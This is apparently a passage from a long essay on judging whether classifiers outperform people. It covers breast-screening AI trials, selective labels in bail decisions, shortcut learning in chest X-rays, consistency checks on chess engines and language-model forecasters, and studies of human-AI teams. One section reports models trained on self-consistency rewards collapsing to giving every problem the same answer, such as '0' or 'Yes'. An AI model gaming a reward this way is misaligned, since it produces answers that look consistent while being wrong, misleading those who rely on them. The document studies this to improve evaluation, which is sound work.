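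The trial doesn't show that the classifier is more accurate than a radiologist, since a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. In a news release that HealthDay quotes, Gommers likewise describes a radiologist still doing the reading, with AI's support. A classifier can improve radiologists' results even if it is less accurate than they are. If it catches ten cancers that they miss and misses 30 that they catch, it is worse than they are, but radiologists who look again at its alarms may find ten more cancers. The result also depends on how far radiologists follow AI's advice. MASAI supports a claim about radiologists and AI together, compared with double reading by radiologists in Sweden.

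### Trials in which AI reads alone

The closest thing to a direct comparison of a classifier with humans is ScreenTrustCAD, which Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and a classifier each read mammograms from 55,581 women, and the radiologists did not see the classifier's results. The classifier flagged 246 of the cancers found, and 250 were flagged by at least one radiologist. The classifier alone was therefore non-inferior to two radiologists.

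In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a mammogram that only the classifier flagged went to a meeting of radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman. If they wrongly dismissed the alarm, nobody did a biopsy and the classifier got no credit for finding the cancer. Verification bias can therefore affect a prospective study too. The British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, had a similar safeguard. When a classifier recommended recalling a woman and the human readers didn't, two or three senior readers decided.

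*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which AI alone could clear women but not recall them. It cleared those at low risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the other women's scans. Every woman also had standard double reading, so a cancer that the AI wrongly cleared could still be found. The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard double reading, and reduced the radiologists' workload by 64%. It also recalled 15% more women, too large an increase to count as non-inferior.

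The EDITH trial, which began recruiting in November 2026, will test whether AI can replace one of the two readers, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). A human would still read every mammogram. The trial will include nearly 700,000 women. The UK screens women every three years, and interval cancers are more common there, at about 2.9 per 1,000 women in Kelly and colleagues' data. An evenly split trial of EDITH's size would have about an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

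ScreenTrustMRI came closer to checking AI alarms that radiologists hadn't raised. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that AI rated the cancer risk of women whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative. In a randomised trial of 1,315 women, the researchers then compared high-risk women who had an MRI scan with those who didn't. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had an interval cancer or one that was large or had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI. The difference is large, though it rests on only about 20 women with such cancers.

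MRI also reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000, so the rate without it must have been at least that high. This is at least 11 times the rate in MASAI's control group, although the two trials had different populations and slightly different follow-up. The AI had found a group in which many cancers were present or about to appear after radiologists had seen nothing wrong. But the AI only estimated risk, with MRI used for diagnosis, and the great majority of the women it selected did not develop cancer.

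### When the decision prevents the outcome

A missed cancer often comes to light eventually. But if a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody will ever know whether that person would have returned to court. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*, because the human decision that a classifier competes with also determines which cases get true labels.

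Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them fail to appear in court. An algorithm would also release 700, but not quite the same ones.

| | Defendants | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 600 | 90 |
| Only the judge releases | 100 | 50 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 100 | unknown (0 to 100) |
| Both jail | 200 | none |

The algorithm would therefore have between 90 and 190 failures. The judge jailed 100 of the defendants whom the algorithm would release, and the algorithm beats the judge only if fewer than 50 of those 100 would have failed.

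Among the 600 defendants whom both would release, 15% failed. If the 100 jailed defendants would have failed at the same rate, the algorithm's total would be 105 failures, a quarter fewer than the judge's. That estimate is too low if the judge jailed them because of something that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom, since they would then be riskier than released defendants with the same records.

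Comparing judges can narrow the range. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a more lenient judge releases 850 of another 1,000 defendants. The algorithm would release 660 of those 850, and 95 of the 660 failed. It would also release 40 of the people she jailed, so its total failures would be between 95 and 135. The strict judge released the same number of people and had 140 failures. The algorithm has fewer even in the worst case, although a difference of five could easily be sampling error. A judge who released everyone would remove the uncertainty about labels.

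Lakkaraju and colleagues use a related method called contraction. It starts with the 850 people the lenient judge released and has the algorithm jail the 150 it rates riskiest, which leaves 700 whose outcomes are known. If fewer than 140 of those 700 failed, the lenient judge and the algorithm together did better than the strict judge. This result approximates how the algorithm would do alone only if the algorithm would also have jailed most of the people the lenient judge jailed.

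Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas to New York City bail cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In their simulations, an algorithm reduced failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures. These figures rely on estimating outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records, and hidden information makes those estimates doubtful. They also compared the algorithm with stricter judges by contraction, which needs no such estimates, and the algorithm still performed better.

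Both ways of comparing judges assume that the strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants. Random assignment would ensure this, but a judge who always works the night shift may see different cases. Both methods also assume that a judge affects the outcome only by deciding on release. If the lenient judge also sets conditions that help people return to court, for example, the defendants she releases will fail less often than they would have if the strict judge had released them, which will make the algorithm look better than it is.

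A more basic assumption is that the judge is only trying to prevent the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge may jail someone with a low risk of missing court because of concerns about violence, or release someone with a higher risk because that person would lose their job in jail. Outcome data can show that the algorithm predicts missed court dates better without showing that it makes better bail decisions.

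### Labels that come from records

Some tasks avoid selective labels because the true label is already on file for everyone. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a classifier on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it correctly identified the man's about 97% of the time. Eye specialists had not known that these photographs revealed a person's sex, and anyone who can't see the difference would guess right about half the time.

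The agreement bounds would be useless here. Two people who guess agree on 50% of photographs, so the upper bound on their accuracy is √0.50, or 71%. Even a perfect classifier would match their majority label only half the time, so the lower bound on its accuracy would be 50%. The patients' records show immediately whether the classifier is right. They may contain clerical errors, but those errors don't come from misreading retinas.

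Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Their labels were the patients' own descriptions of their race, so the labels were correct by definition. By the same measure, their classifiers ranked pairs of images from other institutions correctly 91% to 99% of the time for X-rays, 87% to 96% for chest CT scans and 81% for mammograms. Radiologists can't normally tell a patient's race from such images.

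These are probably the clearest cases of classifiers surpassing people at reading images, although few doctors have ever needed to learn either task. The results also don't show what the classifiers are detecting. Gichoya and colleagues tested body mass index, breast density and the distribution of diseases, and none of them predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The classifiers even worked on images too degraded for people to make out any anatomy. A classifier built for another task, such as diagnosis, might also detect race and use it as a clue, even if nobody intends it to.

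### Shortcuts that fail at the next hospital

A classifier can score well against correct labels by using a clue that has nothing to do with the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where about 34% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A classifier could also identify an X-ray's institution more than 99.9% of the time.

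Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, a rule based only on the institution each came from can identify the one with pneumonia about 86% of the time. The rule is to pick the Mount Sinai X-ray, and to guess when both came from the same place. The classifier trained on both institutions was right 93% of the time on new X-rays from them, but only 82% of the time on X-rays from a third, Indiana University. When the researchers exaggerated the difference in pneumonia rates between the first two, scores on their X-rays rose but scores at Indiana didn't improve.

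The labels in that study came from radiologists' reports, but better labels would not have solved the problem. Even if a biopsy-quality test had confirmed every case of pneumonia, the Mount Sinai X-rays would still have looked different and contained most of the cases. A radiologist who ignored such differences could do worse than the classifier on the pooled X-rays but better everywhere else.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a more extreme example. Many early datasets took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so a classifier could label the images correctly by recognising the collection instead of the disease. Classifiers trained on such data were almost perfect on new images from the same collections, but much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers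 traced some of the classifiers' decisions to text markers on the X-rays and to the position of the patients' shoulders.

The usual safeguard is external validation, which means testing the classifier at places that supplied none of its training data. This exposes a shortcut only if the clue it relies on is missing or works differently at the new place. If sicker patients at every hospital are X-rayed with a portable machine, a classifier that recognises the machine will still pass. Testing within groups can help, for example by comparing only patients whose X-rays came from the same machine.

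Accuracy can also fall in a new setting even when a classifier hasn't learned a shortcut. After their retrospective study, Kelly and colleagues ran the breast cancer classifier alongside normal screening at 12 sites in London, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used images from around 2016 to set its threshold for recalling women, and the new images came from 2023 and 2024. The classifier would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

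The classifier still ranked suspicious breasts above healthy ones about as well as before, so the main fault was in the threshold. Newer mammography machines were probably part of the cause. In the retrospective data, the classifier had recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer model and 6.3% of those screened on an older one from the same manufacturer. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had to base this adjustment on recall rates because they would not know which alarms were right for up to three years.

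## Consistency checks that people can verify

Consistency checks compare a model's answers to related questions, which can expose some mistakes without true labels or later outcomes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed them for models that may be more accurate than people.

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong, no matter how Argentina does, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage.

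Each check pairs a relation between inputs, *P*, with a relation between answers, *Q*. People must be able to verify that *P* holds, and *P* must guarantee that the true answers satisfy *Q*. In the example, *P* is "the first event can't happen without the second" and *Q* is "the first probability is no higher than the second". If *P* holds and the model's answers violate *Q*, at least one of the answers is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

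Software engineers have used this idea since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. It must return the same result for *x* and −*x*, so a tester can catch an error without knowing the correct square. Engineers often use the method because correct outputs are hard to obtain, and Fluri and colleagues apply it where people may be unable to obtain them at all.

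### How violations limit accuracy

Consistency violations set a minimum error rate, just as disagreements between two labellers do. If a classifier gives different labels to 5% of pairs that must share a label, such as a photograph and its mirror image, its average error rate is at least half that, 2.5%. It may be much higher, because the check can't detect pairs whose labels are both wrong in the same way. If two numerical answers that should be equal differ by *d*, their average error is at least *d*/2.

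This limit applies only to the average error over both versions. If the altered versions are unnatural, as with deliberately misspelled text, all the errors could be on those versions and none on the originals. The pairs must also be a random sample, because searching for violations can prove that errors exist but doesn't show how common they are.

A consistency check gives only an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy, but a certificate requires a lower limit. The check can refute a claim that the classifier above is 98% accurate, but it can't confirm that the classifier is better than people.

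### Inconsistent ratings from a superhuman chess engine

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). People can't reliably judge these ratings, but they can tell when two positions should have equal ratings. Fluri and colleagues tested four such cases, adjusting the ratings for whose turn it was. They used positions from master-level games for three of the checks. The fourth check rotated the board, which changes the game if there are pawns on it, so they used randomly generated positions without pawns.

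| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

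Large differences were rare, occurring in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black that let White force checkmate, a mistake that a beginner can recognise. After the move was played, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0%.

More computation reduced violations, but less than proportionally. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of violations on recommended moves fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a violation.

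The researchers found more of the worst failures with a genetic algorithm than with random search. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random positions, keeps those with the largest rating differences, and repeatedly combines and alters them. In its first run, about 45 of the 50,000 positions it examined (0.09%) had a difference above 0.75, compared with about five (0.01%) in a random search of the same size. At that rate, a random test of 1,000 positions would probably have found none.

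Engines that play equally well can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of another engine, Stockfish, to match Leela's strength. One version evaluates positions with a neural network, the other with hand-written rules. Swapping White and Black changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions for the neural network version and 1.4% for the rule-based version. The rule-based version was probably more consistent because it searched many more positions to reach the same strength.

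### Forecasts and legal decisions in 2023

The same study tested the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions about future events. The researchers gave each model's inconsistency on a set of related questions a score from 0 to 1, and called a score above 0.2 a strong violation.

| Check | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
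| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of a question get the same answer | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a sports record or running total move in only one direction over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equal the probability of B times the probability of A given B, since both products are the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4's much worse score on this check isn't comparable with its scores on the others, because the Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two products. Products of 0.30 and 0.25 therefore score 0.22, a strong violation, while a five-point error in the probabilities of an event and its opposite scores only 0.05.

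Randomness explains only a small part of these results. When asked the same question four times in identical words, GPT-3.5-turbo gave strongly different answers in about 6% of cases, compared with about 30% when the question was worded four different ways.

For the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether each of 1,560 real defendants should get bail. The researchers then gave it ten altered versions of each criminal record, five milder and five more serious. In 78 cases (5%), its decision moved in the wrong direction, for example towards release after the record became more serious. Most of these changes involved an answer of "undecided". Only three refusals became approvals when the record got worse, and seven approvals became refusals when it got better. This check doesn't require knowing what defendants did after release, but it assumes that a longer or more serious record is never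 a reason for leniency.

The researchers also tested a classifier that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed the prediction, but rewording the fact that the classifier weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. A tester who can see inside a model can therefore find failures that random changes would miss.

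### Newer models pass the simple checks

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the method to ten checks and treated a model's probabilities as prices at which anyone could bet. They measured inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee. For an event and its opposite, probabilities of 50% and 60% give a score of about 0.01, and probabilities of 89% and 1% give about 0.06. Both pairs add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is larger when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 0.01 or more on over half of such pairs.

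Models have since become better at simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handled nested and mutually exclusive events reliably. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in 0% to 10% of cases. But when a forecast should have risen or fallen steadily with the strength of a cause, their forecasts were out of order in 28% to 33% of cases.

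Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on a harder task, which requires inferring something that the question doesn't state. One item asks whether a textile plant will close, given reports from three sources and their past records. From the evidence, one of the sources, a newspaper, has a 0.258 probability of being careful. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be:

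0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each number separately, so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from those implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Models that wrote longer reasoning were no more consistent.

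### Why passing proves little

A classifier that gives every item the same label passes every test that requires two versions of an item to share a label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that such a classifier is completely consistent, but that its accuracy may be only one divided by the number of categories.

Tests that require two items to get different labels would catch this classifier. For example, adding "not" to "the film was good" should change the label. But with two categories, a classifier that is wrong about every item passes every test of both kinds, because reversing all the labels doesn't change which pairs match. Equations that estimate accuracy from agreement rates have the same problem, since they also hold if every classifier's accuracy is swapped for its error rate. A single item with a known true label could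 expose the reversed classifier.

More realistic classifiers can also pass consistency checks while giving wrong answers, because the checks mainly catch mistakes that depend on incidental details. The film-review imitator will probably label a sarcastic review "positive" no matter how a researcher rewords it, as long as the sarcasm remains.

Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens by applying 36 relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests, using datasets with human labels. On SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset used earlier for SemBERT's certificate, the models had answered the original item wrongly in roughly 28% of the tests they passed and 32% of those they failed, taking the dataset's labels as correct. Passing a test was therefore almost no evidence that the original answer was right. The checks missed roughly four fifths of the wrong original answers, probably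 because a model that gets an item wrong often gets the altered version wrong too.

### When the two versions differ in meaning

A violation proves an error only if the relation between the inputs holds. This is easy to guarantee for a rotated chessboard but difficult for a reworded sentence. Cho and colleagues inspected 967 violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed too much or too little. One test of robustness to misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a careful person might not understand either.

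False alarms weaken the limit on accuracy. If a classifier gives different labels to 5% of pairs and all of those pairs should share a label, its average error rate is at least 2.5%. If only 62% of them should, the lower bound falls to 1.55%.

Repeating a test doesn't remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran failed tests ten times each. Of the false alarms caused by a faulty alteration, 46% recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. A model may give different answers to two differently worded questions every time because the questions differ in meaning. People therefore have to check whether the questions in a sample of pairs mean the same thing, ideally before seeing the model's answers, so that they aren't tempted to excuse a failure by finding a difference.

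### Does consistency track accuracy?

More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, though the strength of the relationship depends on the check. Paleka and colleagues measured the accuracy of forecasters built on several language models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Overall inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. For the rule that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both A and B, the correlation was 0.69 to 0.92. For the rule about an event and its opposite, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.67.

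A forecaster can pass some checks by answering 50% to everything, which helps to explain the difference. This strategy passes seven of the ten checks perfectly, including the one about an event and its opposite. It fails the two checks that multiply conditional probabilities and the one that breaks "A or B" into "A" and "B but not A". On questions drawn from news articles, the betting measure of inconsistency correlated most strongly with the Brier score for these three checks. A check is probably more informative if a forecaster can't pass it this way.

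Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. General ability doesn't seem to explain all of it, since error rates on the MMLU knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at only 0.38 to 0.55. But Paleka and colleagues tested a limited range of forecasters and caution that the pattern may not hold for future ones.

Consistency can also help identify which of a single model's answers are unreliable. For all seven models in Potash's study, larger inconsistencies were associated with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Errors in the direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the inconsistency was large as when it was small. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

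When the direct and implied answers conflicted, which one was better depended on the model. The implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of such cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Finding this out required the true probabilities, which Potash had because he generated the items from known numbers.

Consistent answers could also be wrong. Even where GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were almost perfectly consistent, its average error was equivalent to about six percentage points for a probability near 50%. Some of that error arose because many items used vague words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

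### Tuning a model to the checks

Improving a model on one consistency check can make it worse on others, which suggests that consistency is not a single underlying ability. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and consider both before answering. Strong violations on an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But they rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions, and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule, although the latter increase was only five cases out of 51. GPT-3.5-turbo also got worse on reworded questions but improved on Bayes' rule, so the side effects were hard to predict.

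Paleka and colleagues used a program that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and moved its answers to the nearest probabilities that were consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Training for accuracy affected consistency less uniformly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to predict recorded events. By the betting measure, the model's overall inconsistency fell by 15%, and its inconsistency on "A and B" questions fell by 75%. But its inconsistency on an event and its opposite rose by 46%, so anyone relying on that check alone would have concluded that training had made the model worse.

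Rewarding consistency alone can be harmful. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched its most common one. Accuracy on new problems roughly doubled at first, and on two of three problem sets it almost matched the accuracy from training with correct answers. With longer training, accuracy collapsed and the model gave nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward because the answers all match.

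Other researchers have seen the same collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave "0" as its final answer. It also answered "0" to an unrelated problem about a spinning wheel. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a medical model that was trained only to keep its answer the same when a question was reworded. It learned to give every question the same answer, such as "Yes". The researchers prevented this by also rewarding correct answers.

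Consistency training can still help when a model's mistakes vary from one version of a question to the next. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained a system that looks up documents before answering, and rewarded it only for giving similar answers to different wordings of the same question. Its accuracy on trivia questions rose from 42.0% to 51.5%. The researchers suggest that the reward filtered out irrelevant material by favouring information that appeared in the documents for several wordings.

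The opposite happened in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), which trained a model to read charts using its own most common answer as the label. On chart types it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy fell by 10 to 27 percentage points when researchers took its most common answer across several drawings of the same data. On scatter plots, where its most common answer was often wrong from the start, training mainly made it repeat the wrong answer more consistently.

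## Whether people can tell which single decisions are right

A certificate describes a classifier's accuracy over many items, but it doesn't identify the items the classifier gets wrong. For example, patients' records prove that a classifier can tell men's retinas from women's far better than eye specialists can. But a specialist who sees one photograph and the classifier's answer, "male", can't tell whether that answer is wrong. People often have the final say over a classifier's decisions, and their review improves the results only if they can find its mistakes.

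### When overriding a better classifier pays

When a person and a classifier disagree about which of two categories is correct, exactly one of them is right. Each override therefore either adds a correct answer or removes one, so overriding improves accuracy only if people are right in more than half of the cases they override.

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of items and a person on 80%, with independent errors. Out of 100 items, the classifier alone is right on 19 and the person alone is right on 4. If the person overrides the classifier in all 23 disputes, accuracy falls to 80%. If the person overrides it in six and is right in three, accuracy stays at 95%. Accuracy rises above 95% only if more of the overrides are right than wrong.

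This gets harder as classifiers improve. If the classifier were 99% accurate, the person would be right in only about 4% of disputes, compared with 17% before. With more than two categories, both sides may be wrong, and overriding the classifier then doesn't affect accuracy. In the remaining overrides, the person still has to be right more than half the time for accuracy to improve.

### What happens when people see a classifier's answers

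*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Results included | Combination compared with | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | 0.64 |
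| All | The better of the two | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | The better of the two | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | The better of the two | −0.54 |

The first row is weak evidence that people can spot mistakes, because anyone who copied a better classifier would also improve. In the last row, which is the relevant one for a classifier that outperforms people, human involvement made the results worse.

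One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who are more accurate than the AI also lose little accuracy by sticking to their own answers, which probably explains part of the pattern. But that can't explain the nine-point gain on birds. To achieve it, people must have recognised many of the cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong.

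The same researchers updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the 2024 analysis. Dividing the task between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, though these associations may reflect other differences between the studies.

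*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment detailed enough to count how often people were right and wrong to depart from a model's answer. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could consult a chatbot. They knew the chatbot was usually right, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% at the start to 71% at the end, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the chatbot's direct answers.

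Participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Their overall score implies that they also failed to give the right answer on roughly 100 of the 576 that it had got right. They were therefore right only about 42% of the time when they departed from the model's direct answer. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information. So some people could find mistakes, but not often enough to offset the times they departed from a right answer.

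More time didn't solve the problem in a second study, where 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online after reading the model's answer. They scored 74%, or 73% if the model also suggested what to look up, and the model's answers were again 75% accurate. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

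### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good classifier

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw a classifier's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The reference standard was the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, so the study measured closeness to expert opinion.

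By that standard, the classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the classifier's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the classifier did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The classifier had no average effect on radiologists' accuracy because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better when the classifier was confident that a disease was absent, and worse when it gave a probability of disease in the middle of the range. The classifier also helped when radiologists were unsure, but made them less accurate when they were already confident that nothing was wrong.

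Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the classifier's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 where 1 would be correct, compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated its reading as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of disease before the X-ray, and a radiologist and a classifier each raise that to 70% because of the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent would multiply their odds to get (7/3)², which is a probability of 84%. The correct answer is still 70%, because the classifier has added no new evidence.

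Underweighting alone would only have made the classifier's help less useful, but double counting can push an estimate in the wrong direction. This happened in the experiment when the classifier gave a probability between 20% and 60%. Radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas correct use of the same evidence would have lowered them. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the classifier alone.

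Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether overrides are justified. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year after a hospital system introduced an AI tool, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, both the radiologist and the tool found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The override could have been wrong, or treatment could have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan.

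A wrong prediction can also mislead someone who would have been right alone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made the right treatment decision in 62% of cases without AI and in 50% when they saw an incorrect prediction. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy was 55%, but false negatives also increased. In a randomised crossover study reported in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 physicians handled consultations better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. But they could have improved by following its advice without being able to recognise its mistakes.

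### Letting a formula settle the disputes

Human labels can contain useful information even when people use a classifier's answers badly. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, had people and classifiers label images separately and combined the results by formula:

probability of category *j* ∝ (how often the person gives this label when the truth is *j*) × (classifier's probability for *j*)

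The formula assumes that the two make independent errors within each category. It also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that the classifier is right on 70% of the items to which it gives a probability of 70%.

When there are two categories and a person is equally accurate on both, the person's answer should prevail in a disagreement if the classifier's confidence is lower than the person's accuracy. This rule doesn't require the person to judge whether the classifier is right. For example, an 80% accurate person should prevail over a classifier that is 70% sure, but not over one that is 90% sure.

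On one set of images, people had an error rate of 4.6%, the classifier 6.1% and the combination 2.9%. On a harder set of distorted images, the figures were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. As few as ten true labels were enough to estimate the formula's settings. In both comparisons the classifier was slightly less accurate than people. The benefit of combining them would shrink if the classifier were far more accurate than people or had learned to make the same mistakes.

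### Testing whether an expert knows something extra

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this. The null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same recorded data, the expert's judgment is unrelated to the outcome.

The test has four steps:

1. Pair cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
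2. Count the expert's errors.
3. Create many artificial datasets by tossing a coin for each pair and swapping the expert's two judgments if it lands heads.
4. Calculate how often an artificial dataset has no more errors than the real one, with ties split at random. This share is the *p*-value, apart from a small correction for the number of datasets.

Swapping an expert's judgments between cases with identical recorded data should make no difference on average if the expert is using only that data, but should usually add errors if the expert is noticing something else.

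The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine items such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers treated doctors' decisions to admit or discharge as predictions of whether the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital after being sent home. By this measure the doctors were 55% accurate, because they admitted 86% of patients to avoid missing anyone. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been 79% accurate, but it would have admitted only 73% of those who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

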